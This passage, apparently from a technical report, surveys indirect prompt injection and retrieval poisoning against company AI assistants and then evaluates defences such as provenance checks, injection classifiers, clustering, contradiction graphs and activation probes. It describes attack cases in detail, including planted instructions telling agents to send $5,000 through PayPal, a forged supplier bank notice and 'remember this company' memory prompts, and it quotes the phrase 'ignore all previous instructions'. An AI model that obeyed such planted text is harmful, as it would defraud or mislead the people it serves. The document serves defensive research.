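### Companies that plant recommendations

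Some people plant instructions to influence the assistant's advice rather than to steal data. Microsoft (2026) calls one version "AI Recommendation Poisoning". A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that to memory, it may favour the company in conversations weeks later.

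Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for making the buttons was already available, marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

This attack has features of both direct and indirect injection. The user is the victim, as in an indirect attack, but the planted text arrives as the user's own message, as in a direct one. A check on retrieved passages would miss it, and a model trained to trust its user over its documents would give the text the same priority as the user's instructions. The same request hidden in an email or document would be ordinary indirect injection.

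There is also no outgoing stolen data for defenders to detect. They can instead inspect the link, which contains the whole prompt, or the saved memory. Microsoft suggests searching emails and Teams messages for links to AI assistants that include words such as "remember" or "trusted source". That search should find the buttons in use today, but a company could evade it by wording its prompt differently.

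Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many assistants saved the instructions or changed their recommendations. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud supplier is hypothetical, and it reports that several behaviours previously demonstrated in Copilot no longer worked. Even so, purchasing departments are perhaps more likely to meet this form of injection than any other, because it costs almost nothing and a timber supplier that would never steal a contract might still install a button that promotes its own products.

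### Planted instructions on the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) is the largest independent survey. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injected instructions. After reviewing the matches to remove tutorials and news articles, they confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Results from two services that scan internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387.

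Site operators had themselves planted about 81% of the instructions found in Common Crawl, and the most common template told the model to return random numbers. Most of the instructions were not attempts at theft. Across the full collection, about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to identify AI bots and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases.

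Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials on 13 models that were summarising web pages. The models followed planted instructions in at most 8% of trials, and the rates were highest for smaller models and plain text. When the page kept its original structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Company assistants that rely on software to reduce documents to plain text before indexing may therefore lose clues that help the model ignore planted instructions.

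Google's security researchers also searched Common Crawl and, in April 2026, reported finding pranks, attempts to promote businesses and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. They found only a few attempts to steal data, all unsophisticated. They also found some commands to delete a user's files but thought these were unlikely to work. Detections in Google's malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the increase could represent many new cases or very few.

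Two security companies published collections of cases. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described 12 cases and identified 22 techniques for hiding or wording the instructions. The most elaborate case was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", on a page with 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad-checking system in use. Other pages contained instructions for agents to buy running shoes, delete a database or send $5,000 through PayPal.

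The following month, Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten examples from live websites. One was the same $5,000 PayPal instruction on the same website, so adding up the companies' cases would count at least one of them twice. Others look more like jokes or exercises than crimes. One asks for a poem about corn, and another, which Sewani classes as API key theft, also tells the assistant not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest.

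Both companies sell protection against these attacks, and both describe them as actively weaponised. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that people are planting harmful instructions on live sites. Sewani writes that every case ends with a real-world action, but he documents no victim and no completed payment, deletion or theft. He also suggests that shared templates point to organised tooling. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compared the Google and Forcepoint findings, noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. The templates may be shared simply because anyone can copy "ignore all previous instructions" from a blog post.

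The web surveys are mildly reassuring about the pages an assistant is likely to open, but much less so about company email, because they can't cover private mailboxes. They also record only what people planted, not what assistants did after reading it. The researchers mostly searched for well-known phrases, so they might well have missed the EchoLeak email even with access to it, since it was written as ordinary advice to an employee and never mentioned AI.

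## The case for checking content before the model reads it

A planted text that never enters the context can't change the model's answer or trigger an action. This is the main argument for context-integrity checks on retrieved text and its origin. If the purchasing assistant drops the fraudster's email between the index and the context, the email can't affect the answer, however persuasive it is or however susceptible the model is to it.

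These checks also require no changes to the model. Many companies rent their model from a provider and can't retrain it, but they can put a filter between the search step and the model. Bin Munir and colleagues argue that filtering is more practical than retraining the retriever to withstand attacks, because retraining is expensive and engineers would have to repeat it as new attacks appeared. The same filter can work with different models and document collections.

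A filter can also leave evidence. Staff can look at a removed passage, see who sent it and restore it if the filter was wrong. If a model ignores a planted instruction without reporting it, the company may never learn of the attack.

Some checks look at who wrote a text, some look for instructions in it, and others compare it with the rest of the retrieved passages.

### Checking where a text came from

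An origin check doesn't depend on a document's wording, so better writing doesn't help an attacker get past it. The system records the author, sender or uploader of each document and keeps that record with every passage it takes from it.

A hash can show whether anyone has changed a document since the hash was computed. A hash function turns text of any length into a short, fixed-length string, and changing even one character produces a completely different string. Suppose the furniture maker stores the hash of the Northgate contract the day it is signed. When the assistant retrieves the contract a year later, software computes the hash again and compares the two. If they match, nobody has changed the account from 2210 to 7745.

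But a matching hash shows only that the text is unchanged, not that it is true. If the mail server hashes the fraudster's email on arrival, the email will pass every later check as long as nobody alters it.

A digital signature also ties the text to a sender. The sender computes the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact text. A stranger can't forge Northgate's signature, but someone who has broken into Northgate's systems may be able to use its key. An honest clerk can also sign a notice with a mistyped account number.

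The company could also use access rights, which are less selective. It could let the assistant answer questions about bank details only from a supplier register that two people in finance can edit. The fraudster's email would then have no effect on those answers, however well written it was. But the assistant could no longer use news that arrives by email, which employees often want to ask about.

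A less drastic option is to give each source a trust weight and multiply the similarity score by it. In the purchasing example, invented weights might give this result:

| Passage | Similarity | Trust weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate contract | 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| March invoice | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| January invoice | 0.89 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Colleague's delivery note | 0.74 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
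| Purchasing manual | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Fraudster's email | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

The email drops from first place to sixth, and the manual page telling staff to confirm changed bank details by phone returns to the context. But if the fraudster had uploaded the notice through Northgate's own account on the supplier portal, it would have had a weight of 0.9 and a product of 0.86, and ranked second. A genuine notice from a new address at Northgate would drop as far as the fraudster's email.

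There is little research on these checks. Xu and colleagues count 42 attack papers that start by planting material in the collection, but only four defence papers that mainly protect the collection or trace problems back to it. Two of the four deal with origin before an answer goes wrong: D-RAG decentralises access control and the records of where documents came from, and Proof-Carrying Answers uses cryptography to link an answer to its evidence. The other two trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible. Xu and colleagues recommend more work on origin because planted text is becoming too fluent for filters that look for abnormal wording. That seems right, but so far the case for origin checks is based more on reasoning than on experiments.

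### Detecting planted instructions

The simplest instruction detector searches for known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the pattern-matching part of an open-source detector called prompt-shield on 8,276 attack prompts from three public benchmarks. It caught about 92% of attacks that explicitly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35–45% of indirect attacks that lacked such keywords.

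**Trained classifiers** learn from examples of harmless and injected text instead of matching a list of phrases. They are usually small and fast. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for instance, has versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters. It is part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of guardrails that Meta uses in production. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework as a final layer of defence.

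The input to a classifier is a piece of text, such as a retrieved passage. The classifier turns the text into vectors, and one of them, *h*, serves as a summary of the whole piece. Multiplying *h* by a learned matrix gives two numbers, z₀ for "harmless" and z₁ for "injected". A standard formula converts these into a score between 0 and 1:

p = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁)

If z₀ is 1 and z₁ is 3, the score is about 0.88. Flagging the text whenever z₁ is larger than z₀ is the same as using a threshold of 0.5.

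A classifier can be trained on examples that lead it to wrongly treat words like "ignore" as proof of an attack. *InjecGuard* (2024), whose classifier is also known as PIGuard, tested for this with NotInject, a collection of harmless texts that contain such words. Four earlier open-source classifiers labelled fewer than 60% of the texts correctly, when random guessing would get 50%. The paper reports that its own classifier did much better on these texts while still detecting attacks.

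**Known-answer tests** try the suspicious text on a model and see whether it disrupts a simple task. In *DataSentinel* (2025), the defender generates a random secret key, for example seven characters long. A separate detection model then receives an instruction to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows, with the retrieved text placed directly after it. With *g* for the detection model, *s* for the instruction, *x* for the retrieved text and *k* for the key, the rule is:

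flag *x* if *k* does not appear in g(s + x)

If the email tells its reader to open a web page, the detection model may try to do that and fail to repeat the key. The key is either in the output or it isn't, so there is no score to adjust. The test needs a detection model that is fairly easy to distract, because one that ignored every planted instruction would pass every email. The test has an advantage over pattern matching because it depends on how the text affects a model rather than on particular wording.

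**Task-aware judges** are language models that receive both the user's request and the retrieved text. They check whether the text contains instructions the request doesn't require, and output either a yes or no, or a score to compare with a threshold. In the delivery-date attack, the judge would receive an email with a request for contract prices, along with the employee's question, which was only about deliveries. A classifier that receives only the email has less information to judge it by, since looking up a price might be a normal request in another conversation. Developers can add a custom check to LlamaFirewall by writing a prompt for a language model, and could build a task-aware judge this way.

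Judge models can be attacked too, because they also read the planted text, which could contain instructions addressed to them. A company should at least run the judge without tools or access to other documents, so that an attacker who manipulates it can only cause a wrong verdict.

### Removing the instruction and keeping the document

Deleting a whole document because of one bad line can remove information the company needs. A real Northgate invoice with a hidden instruction in it still contains the amount the company owes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, tested whether a filter could cut out such instructions and keep the rest of the document.

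They inserted instructions for phishing, advertising or propaganda at the start, middle or end of documents from two public question sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, with 900 samples in each set. They used five styles of attack. One, fake completion, adds an invented answer to the user's question before the new instruction, so that the model treats the original task as finished.

The original Prompt Guard detected between 40% and almost 100% of the attacks, depending on their style and position. Chen and colleagues then trained their own classifier on SQuAD documents, using only the plainest style of attack. On TriviaQA, it detected 92–100% of the attacks in each style. But it also flagged 12% of harmless TriviaQA documents, and none of the harmless SQuAD documents. TriviaQA's text is messier, with leftover web formatting, and in that respect is probably closer to the documents on a company's shared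 drives.

General-purpose models did worse. Llama 3 8B, which was not given the user's question, flagged 76% of the harmless TriviaQA documents as attacks. Larger or newer models might do much better, and so might a judge that is given the question.

Chen and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning a document once the classifier had flagged it. In segmentation, the classifier checks each sentence separately and the filter deletes the suspicious ones. In extraction, a second trained model writes out the instruction it finds, and software deletes the longest stretch of the document that matches it.

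| Defence | Attack success rate on TriviaQA |
|---|---|
| None | 4–96% |
| Detection and segmentation | 0.1–17% |
| Detection and extraction | 0.1–44% |

The ranges cover three small answering models and all the attack styles and positions. Segmentation did better overall, while extraction worked well on instructions at the end of a document, where attacks were most effective. On harmless documents, cleaning changed the share of correct answers by less than 0.3 percentage points, despite the classifier's false alarms.

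This is encouraging evidence for filters, but the planted instructions were easy to distinguish from the surrounding text. For example, one document about a dinner with George Washington contained an instruction to explain Donald Trump's dedication to literacy. The instructions in the EchoLeak email were written as office advice, so they would have been harder for a sentence-by-sentence filter to detect.

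### Perplexity and similarity

A fluent false statement, such as the fraudster's notice that Northgate has changed banks, contains no instruction for an instruction detector to find. Filters against knowledge poisoning have to look for other signs, such as unnatural wording or disagreement with other passages.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens, it is:

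PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here P is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A text of four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 has a perplexity of about 2.8. If an attacker replaces the last two tokens with gibberish at a probability of 0.001 each, the perplexity rises to about 53. This makes perplexity useful against attacks like the white-box version of PoisonedRAG, whose word swaps often produce nonsense.

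A long, fluent passage can hide a short piece of gibberish, because perplexity averages over all the tokens. RAGuard, the defence in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), therefore measures perplexity in separate chunks of each passage. In the four-token example, the two halves have perplexities of 2.8 and 1,000, and the 1,000 is a much clearer warning than the 53 for the whole text.

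Neither version helps much when a language model has written the whole passage in good English. Bin Munir and colleagues note that such text is often more fluent than genuine web pages. For this case, RAGuard adds a second test that flags passages unusually similar to the question, on the reasoning that attackers have to push their text up the ranking, for example by repeating the question.

The similarity test's threshold would be hard to set for the purchasing assistant, because it would have to fall between the genuine contract's score of 0.93 and the fraudster's email's score of 0.95. Genuine documents that answer a question well also tend to resemble it, especially FAQ pages, which often repeat the question word for word.

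Filters like these work better if the system retrieves more passages than it needs, so that enough remain after filtering. *GuardRAG* (2026) retrieves ten candidates instead of the usual five. It also measures the share of genuine passages that the filter removes, which matters because a missing contract can harm a company as much as a planted email.

### TrustRAG

Attackers who plant several documents for one question often generate them from the same prompt, so the documents resemble one another. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity to find them, then uses a language model to deal with any it misses.

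Suppose the fraudster has planted two emails, and the assistant retrieves them along with the contract and two invoices. TrustRAG first turns each passage into a vector, here with two invented entries:

| Passage | Vector |
|---|---|
| Email A | (0.9, 0.8) |
| Email B | (0.9, 0.7) |
| Contract | (0.2, 0.6) |
| March invoice | (0.4, 0.2) |
| January invoice | (0.3, 0.1) |

A method called K-means then sorts the passages into two groups. It starts with two of the points as centres, say Email A and the contract, and assigns every passage to the nearer one. Email B joins Email A, and the invoices join the contract. K-means moves each centre to the average of its group, giving (0.9, 0.75) and (0.3, 0.3), and assigns the passages again. No passage changes group, so it stops. The emails lie 0.05 from their centre, while the genuine passages lie 0.22 from theirs on average, so the emails are the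 tighter group and therefore the suspicious one.

Before deleting anything, TrustRAG compares the wording within the group using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Email A contains the sentence "Northgate Timber now takes payment at the account ending 7745", and Email B has the same sentence with "payments" instead of "payment". Nine of the ten words match in order, which gives a score of 0.9, high enough to suggest copies. TrustRAG therefore removes both emails, and the model answers from the contract and invoices.

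A single planted email has no copy to match. TrustRAG keeps it at this stage because deleting its group might also delete genuine passages. The language model then generates information about the question from its training, compares this with the retrieved passages, sets aside conflicting or irrelevant material and bases its answer on the more reliable source.

The paper claims that TrustRAG reduces attack success rates by up to 80% and raises accuracy by up to 30%. Its results for a single planted document show how much each stage contributes. These are the attack success rates for PoisonedRAG against Mistral Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters:

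| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 51% | 43% |
| Clustering only | 54% | 40% | 44% |
| Both stages | 13% | 11% | 12% |

Most of the benefit came from the stage that uses what the model learned in training. Mistral Nemo could answer 57–70% of these questions correctly without any documents. Its training data would include nothing about Northgate's bank account, so in a company this stage could only compare the retrieved passages with each other. The published figures therefore probably overstate how well TrustRAG would protect company records from a single false document.

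The clustering stage has a different problem in a company, where legitimate documents can be nearly identical. Two monthly invoices from the same supplier may differ only in date and amount. Their vectors would be very close and their ROUGE-L score very high, so TrustRAG might remove the invoices and keep the fraudster's emails. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) applies a similar filter to a whole document collection, removing documents packed too tightly around a centre, and could also wrongly remove any set of forms or templates.

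### A contradiction graph

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for passages that contradict each other rather than passages that resemble each other. The method is designed for web search, where a result's rank gives some indication of its reliability.

Suppose the purchasing assistant retrieves one planted email. The system first asks the question once for each passage, giving the model only that passage:

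| Rank | Passage | Answer from this passage alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraudster's email | 7745 |
| 2 | Contract | 2210 |
| 3 | March invoice | 2210 |
| 4 | January invoice | 2210 |
| 5 | Delivery note | Doesn't say |

A small natural language inference (NLI) model, trained to judge whether two statements agree or conflict, then compares every pair of answers. If the estimated probability of a contradiction is at least 0.5, the system draws a line between the two passages. Here, lines connect passage 1 to passages 2, 3 and 4. The delivery note has no lines because it contradicts nothing.

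The system now looks for the largest group of passages with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. Five passages form only 32 groups, so software can check them all. The largest with no lines is {2, 3, 4, 5}, which excludes the email. The model therefore writes its final answer from those four passages and gives 2210.

Having the model read each passage separately helps against attacks like CorruptRAG, which give the model a reason to disregard the genuine documents. An attacker can write in the email that older invoices show a closed account, but the model never reads that claim alongside an invoice, and the email's answer, "7745", still contradicts the answers from the other passages. The method would treat a genuine notice of changed bank details the same way if no other document contained the new details.

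The method also fails when false answers outnumber true ones. With three planted emails and two genuine passages, the emails form the largest group. Ties are a problem too. Suppose there are two planted emails, the delivery note, and two genuine passages that give 2210. The note fits with either pair, which makes two groups of three. ReliabilityRAG breaks the tie in favour of the higher-ranked passages. This is reasonable for a search engine whose operators have spent decades fighting manipulation, but a company's index may rank only by similarity, which would put the emails first. Another version of the method uses reliability weights, which a company could set according to each passage's origin.

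Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of a planted passage getting through shrinks rapidly as the number of retrieved passages grows, provided that the attacker controls at most a fifth of them and the NLI model rarely makes mistakes. In particular, the probability that the model finds a false contradiction between two genuine answers must be below μ/m, where *m* is the number of genuine passages and μ is a constant smaller than ½. For 16 genuine passages, the limit is about 3%. Their NLI model labels about 91% of pairs correctly on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, but those scores also count other kinds of mistake, so they don't show whether the model meets the limit.

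Shen and colleagues report that, in experiments, their method resisted attacks better than earlier defences and kept accuracy high on harmless questions. It needs an extra model call for every passage. A related approach takes a vote among the separate answers instead of choosing passages.

### TRIS and RAGSentinel

TRIS, built by Bin Munir and colleagues, combines three filters. Layer 1 turns the passages into vectors with a different encoder from the one used for search, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest group. Layer 2 drops any passage whose first 20 tokens overlap too much with the question. Layer 3 gets a language model's own answer to the question, then removes passages that strongly contradict that answer without evidence of a genuine update. It keeps the passage if the model is unsure.

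Bin Munir and colleagues report their main results for the black-box version of PoisonedRAG with 50 retrieved passages. TRIS reduced the attack success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. These figures come from the default setup, which relies mainly on Layers 1 and 2 and takes about 12 milliseconds per question. They also found that well-tuned versions of rival defences performed about as well, and they don't claim that TRIS is better overall.

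On Natural Questions, the Layer 2 filter alone cut the attack's success rate to 4%. Layer 1 alone cut it to 33%, and Layer 3 alone made no improvement, leaving it at 68%. Most of the headline result therefore comes from detecting that the planted passages start by repeating the question. Layer 2 had almost no effect on the white-box attack, whose opening words don't repeat the question. Layers 1 and 3 together reduced that attack's success rate from about 74% to 28%.

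Unlike TrustRAG, TRIS has had a small test on questions the model couldn't answer by itself. Bin Munir and colleagues tried ten questions about events after the model's training. Layers 1 and 2 removed all 30 planted passages, while Layer 3 made no decision on any of the questions and removed no genuine passages. The same would presumably happen with a question about Northgate's bank account. Layers 1 and 2 would catch the email if it opened with the employee's question, and Layer 3 would contribute nothing.

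TRIS also needs a long list of passages. When the system retrieved only five, the attack succeeded 85–93% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues say this is because so few passages are hard to sort into groups. Another likely reason is that the attacker had planted five passages per question, which left few or no genuine ones to keep. If TRIS rejects every passage, it logs a warning and gives the model the unfiltered list.

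Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, use a separate encoder to measure how each passage affects a model's internal state. The encoder processes the question alone, producing a vector h₀, and then the question with passage *i*, producing hᵢ. The difference is the shift caused by the passage:

δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀

RAGSentinel drops the entries that barely change with any passage and caps the length of unusually large shifts. It then subtracts the average shift, since all the passages share a topic. The remainder should mostly reflect each passage's claims.

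RAGSentinel then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. On a line, this is the ordinary median. The numbers 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 have a median of 2, but the 12 raises their average to 4. A few planted passages therefore can't move the median very far. RAGSentinel scores each passage by how much its direction differs from the median and from its closest neighbours, removes the outliers and keeps at most half of the original passages.

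With the defence, attacks that planted one passage among ten succeeded at most 11% of the time, compared with 24–65% without a defence. These results cover three attacks, three question sets and three small answering models. The defence became less effective as the number of planted passages grew, and with four or more, the models gave the attacker's false answer more often than the correct one.

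Quan and colleagues call the loss of accuracy on harmless questions negligible. That is roughly fair for two of the models, which lost 0–6 percentage points, but Llama 3.1 lost 7–15 points, perhaps because RAGSentinel had discarded half of its evidence. It's also unclear whether the method would detect a false bank account number, because two notices that differ only in the digits 2210 and 7745 might cause almost the same shift. The theoretical guarantee applies only if false passages are clearly separated from genuine ones.

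### Which check could catch which attack

The checks cover different attacks, and no single one covers them all.

| Attack | Origin check | Instruction detector | Comparison of retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False bank notice from a stranger | Likely | No | If genuine passages outnumber it |
| Same notice from Northgate's hijacked mailbox | Unlikely | No | If genuine passages outnumber it |
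| Several near-copies of a false notice | Depends on the sender | No | Clustering, if the list also has genuine passages |
| False notice with gibberish added to raise its rank | Depends on the sender | Unlikely | Perplexity |
| Hidden command in a genuine supplier's invoice | Unlikely | Likely | Only if it changes the answer |
| EchoLeak email | Likely, if outside email is restricted | Microsoft's classifiers missed it; a task-aware judge might not | Unlikely |

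The last two rows show a gap in methods that compare answers. In the delivery-date attack, the planted email could give the correct date and also tell the assistant to leak a price. A contradiction graph would show no disagreement, so the system would keep the email. The system also has a model read every passage before it builds the graph. That model must not have access to tools, or it could carry out the instruction during the check.

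A company could combine the checks by restricting who can add documents about payments, running an instruction detector on everything else and comparing the passages that remain. This would stop more attacks but also cause more false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly remove 2% of harmless passages, together they remove almost 6%. Removing genuine passages can also help the attacker. When Bin Munir and colleagues ran all three TRIS layers on every Natural Questions item, the black-box attack succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 3% for Layers 1 and 2 alone, because Layer 3 sometimes discarded genuine evidence.

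## The case for monitoring how answers and internal signals shift

The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifiers because it read like advice to an employee. A filter has to catch attacks however they are worded, and attackers can word them in endless ways. But planted text does harm only if it changes what the assistant does. The fraudster can present Northgate's new account as a correction, an audit finding or a reminder, yet each version works only if the assistant starts answering 7745 instead of 2210. A planted instruction works only if the assistant makes a tool call or writes something it otherwise wouldn't. The model's output comes from its internal calculations, so those must change as well.

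By this argument, a successful attack always causes a change, but that change may be impossible to distinguish from those caused by legitimate documents. A new price list also changes the assistant's answers, which is the purpose of retrieval.

### Counting answers and tool calls

Response-distribution monitoring compares how often the assistant gives each answer in a recent period and in a baseline period. Software first groups questions with the same meaning, for example by comparing their vectors. It then groups the answers by meaning, so "ring the supplier" and "confirm by phone" count as one answer. Tool calls are easier to count because each tool has a fixed name. The software can also record details of each call, such as the site a web request went to.

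In a hypothetical case, employees at the furniture maker often ask how to confirm a supplier's changed bank details. In the baseline period, the assistant answered "by phone" 96% of the time and "by email" 4% of the time. A fraudster then plants a document telling staff to confirm changes by replying to the email that announced them. The following week, employees ask the question 50 times and the assistant answers "by email" 20 times, compared with the 2 expected at the baseline rate (50 × 0.04).

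The Kullback–Leibler divergence turns this difference into a single number. With pᵢ for the share of answer *i* in the new week and qᵢ for its share in the baseline, it is:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here that gives 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.04) + 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.96) ≈ 0.92 − 0.28 = 0.64 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Identical distributions give zero.

The company also has to decide how large a shift should raise an alarm. If the true rate is still 4%, the chance of 20 or more "by email" answers among 50 is less than one in a hundred trillion, but the chance of five or more is about 5%. A company that tracked 200 questions like this one and raised an alarm at five would get about ten false alarms a week without any attack.

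A rise to 20 is clearly not random, but it may have an innocent cause. Suppose there is no fraudster, and the finance director has rewritten the purchasing manual so that staff confirm changes by emailing the contact named in the supplier's contract. The assistant retrieves the new manual for some wordings of the question and the old one for others, and again answers "by email" 20 times out of 50. The expected count is still 2 and the divergence is still 0.64 nats. Because the frequencies are the same in both cases, someone has to open the passages behind the changed answers and check who wrote them. A new version of the model could also shift the frequencies without any change to the documents.

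The divergence is infinite when the assistant gives an answer that never appeared in the baseline, because qᵢ is then zero. Analysts can avoid this by adding a small count to every answer. For bank accounts, the company could simply raise an alarm whenever the assistant gives a different account number for a supplier than it gave before. Northgate's genuine change of bank would also trigger the alarm, but such changes are rare and staff are supposed to confirm them anyway.

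Answer frequencies are much less useful against a one-off attack on a rare question. If employees ask about Northgate's account once a year, there may be no earlier answer to compare with, and the company may send the payment after the first false answer. Pooling the question with others about supplier accounts gives larger counts, but one wrong answer among 50 is well within normal variation. The damage can also be limited to a narrow set of questions, as Zou and colleagues' test with unrelated questions showed.

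This arithmetic doesn't give a detection rate, which would depend on how often employees repeat a question and how often genuine documents change. Both vary by company.

### Asking questions with known answers

To catch wrong answers to questions that employees rarely ask, a company could have software put a fixed list of questions to the assistant every night and compare its replies with answers that staff have checked. If the list includes a question about Northgate's account number, a poisoned email that arrives on Tuesday afternoon could cause a failed test that night, even if no employee would have asked until June. The tests can also check tool calls, since a question about delivery dates, for instance, should never lead to a request to an unfamiliar website.

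The test questions don't need to match employees' exact wording. The PoisonedRAG attack usually still worked when questions were rephrased, so a planted text that would cause a wrong answer to an employee's question would often cause one in the test too.

The list can cover only questions someone thought to include. A company could easily add every supplier's account number, but not every question an employee might ask about suppliers. Access rights can also cause the tests to miss a poisoned document. If the fraudster's email is in one buyer's mailbox, the assistant retrieves it only for that buyer, so a test account still gets the right answer. The company could run the tests with each employee's permissions, but then a planted instruction might take effect during the test and send out that employee's data. The test system should therefore record tool calls without carrying them out.

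Staff also have to maintain the list. When Northgate really changes banks, the test will fail until someone updates the expected answer. That is arguably an advantage, because someone has to confirm the change.

### Measuring how much the answers vary

A system can also look for signs that the model is unsure. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. The system generates several answers with some randomness and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which builds on the measure to detect hallucinations (claims that a model makes up), gives it as:

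SE(x) = −Σ p(C | x) log p(C | x)

Here *x* is the prompt, *C* is a group of answers with the same meaning, and p(C | x) is that group's share of the answers. If five of ten answers give 2210 and the other five give 7745, the semantic entropy is about 0.69, using natural logarithms. If all ten agree, it is zero.

When the model reads the fraudster's email next to the contract, its answers may vary, and the high entropy would be a useful warning. But if the email changes the answer every time, all ten answers are 7745 and the entropy is zero, as it was before the attack. The measure is therefore best at detecting attacks that succeed only some of the time. It would also flag legitimate documents that conflict, such as price lists from different years.

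Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one. Estimating semantic entropy from the model's internal state takes less, but *SEReDeEP* puts the loss of precision at about 10%. *SEReDeEP* studies hallucination, so its results don't show how well semantic entropy detects poisoning.

### TaskTracker

As a model processes text, each of its layers (successive stages of calculation) computes a list of numbers, called activations or hidden states, for every token. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to recognise an attack. They usually read the activations of the last token in the prompt, because that token can draw on everything before it. The main experiments with these methods used public datasets and collections of test prompts rather than live company traffic.

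Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, compared a model's activations before and after it read external text. Their method, TaskTracker, runs the model on the user's request alone and records the last token's activations, *a₀*. It then runs the model on the request and the retrieved text together and records *a₁*. The difference between them is:

δ = a₁ − a₀

The subtraction removes much of what the user's own request contributed, so the remainder mostly reflects what the retrieved text added. A linear probe then multiplies δ by learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b* and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1:

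score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·δ + b))

Suppose δ has only two entries, the weights are 1 and 5, and the constant is −2. An ordinary email about delivery dates might give δ = (0.1, 0.1) and a score of 0.20. The fraudster's version, which also asks for the contract price, might give δ = (0.1, 0.9) and a score of 0.93.

At a suitable layer, the probes detected kinds of attack that were absent from the training data with an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all six models tested. Abdelnabi and colleagues also checked whether a probe was merely reacting to questions in the text. They gave it pairs of documents containing the same question, in one as an instruction to the model and in the other as a natural part of the prose. Probes on the model's later layers still separated the two almost perfectly.

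TaskTracker's AUROC fell to 0.93 on a harder private collection of about 13,000 examples, which included very long documents, code, several languages and subtly worded injections. A proprietary classifier trained on similar data scored 0.96. Retraining TaskTracker on such data raised its AUROC to 0.99.

In another experiment, Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model summarise ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which are full of requests the model should not act on. A second version of TaskTracker measured the distance between the two internal states. The average distance was 1.15, closer to the figure for attacks (1.57) than for other harmless texts (0.55). It fell to 0.54 when the prompt firmly told the model to ignore any instructions in the conversation. They took this as a sign that the method detects the instructions a model is likely to attend to, which would be an advantage over a filter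 that checks only the words. In an office, though, an email thread in which colleagues ask each other for things could also resemble an attack if the prompt were less firm.

TaskTracker doesn't show whether an attack worked. The distances were similar whether or not the model went on to carry out the planted task.

### Attention Tracker

A model's attention mechanism has many parallel parts called heads, each of which weights earlier tokens differently. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Attention Tracker* that some heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the planted one during an attack, and called this the distraction effect.

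To find these heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 harmless sentences and made attack versions by adding a command to ignore the previous instruction. For each head, they measured the attention from the prompt's last token to the original instruction. They kept a head only if its average for the harmless sentences, minus four standard deviations, was higher than its average for the attacks plus four standard deviations. In Llama 3 8B, about 0.3% of the heads passed this test.

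The detector averages the attention that the chosen heads pay to the instruction:

FS = (1/|H|) × Σ Aₕ(I)

Here *H* is the set of chosen heads and Aₕ(I) is head *h*'s attention to the instruction *I*. A low focus score FS indicates an attack. If two heads placed 60% and 50% of their attention on an employee's question about delivery dates, the score would be 0.55. If a planted command reduced these figures to 20% and 10%, the score would fall to 0.15.

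Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 on two public datasets, tested with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The datasets contained short, self-contained prompts, unlike the long tool outputs that a company assistant reads. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested the method in more realistic settings. Its AUROC averaged 0.89 on emails from an attack competition, but only 0.57, barely better than guessing, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks with simulated tools.

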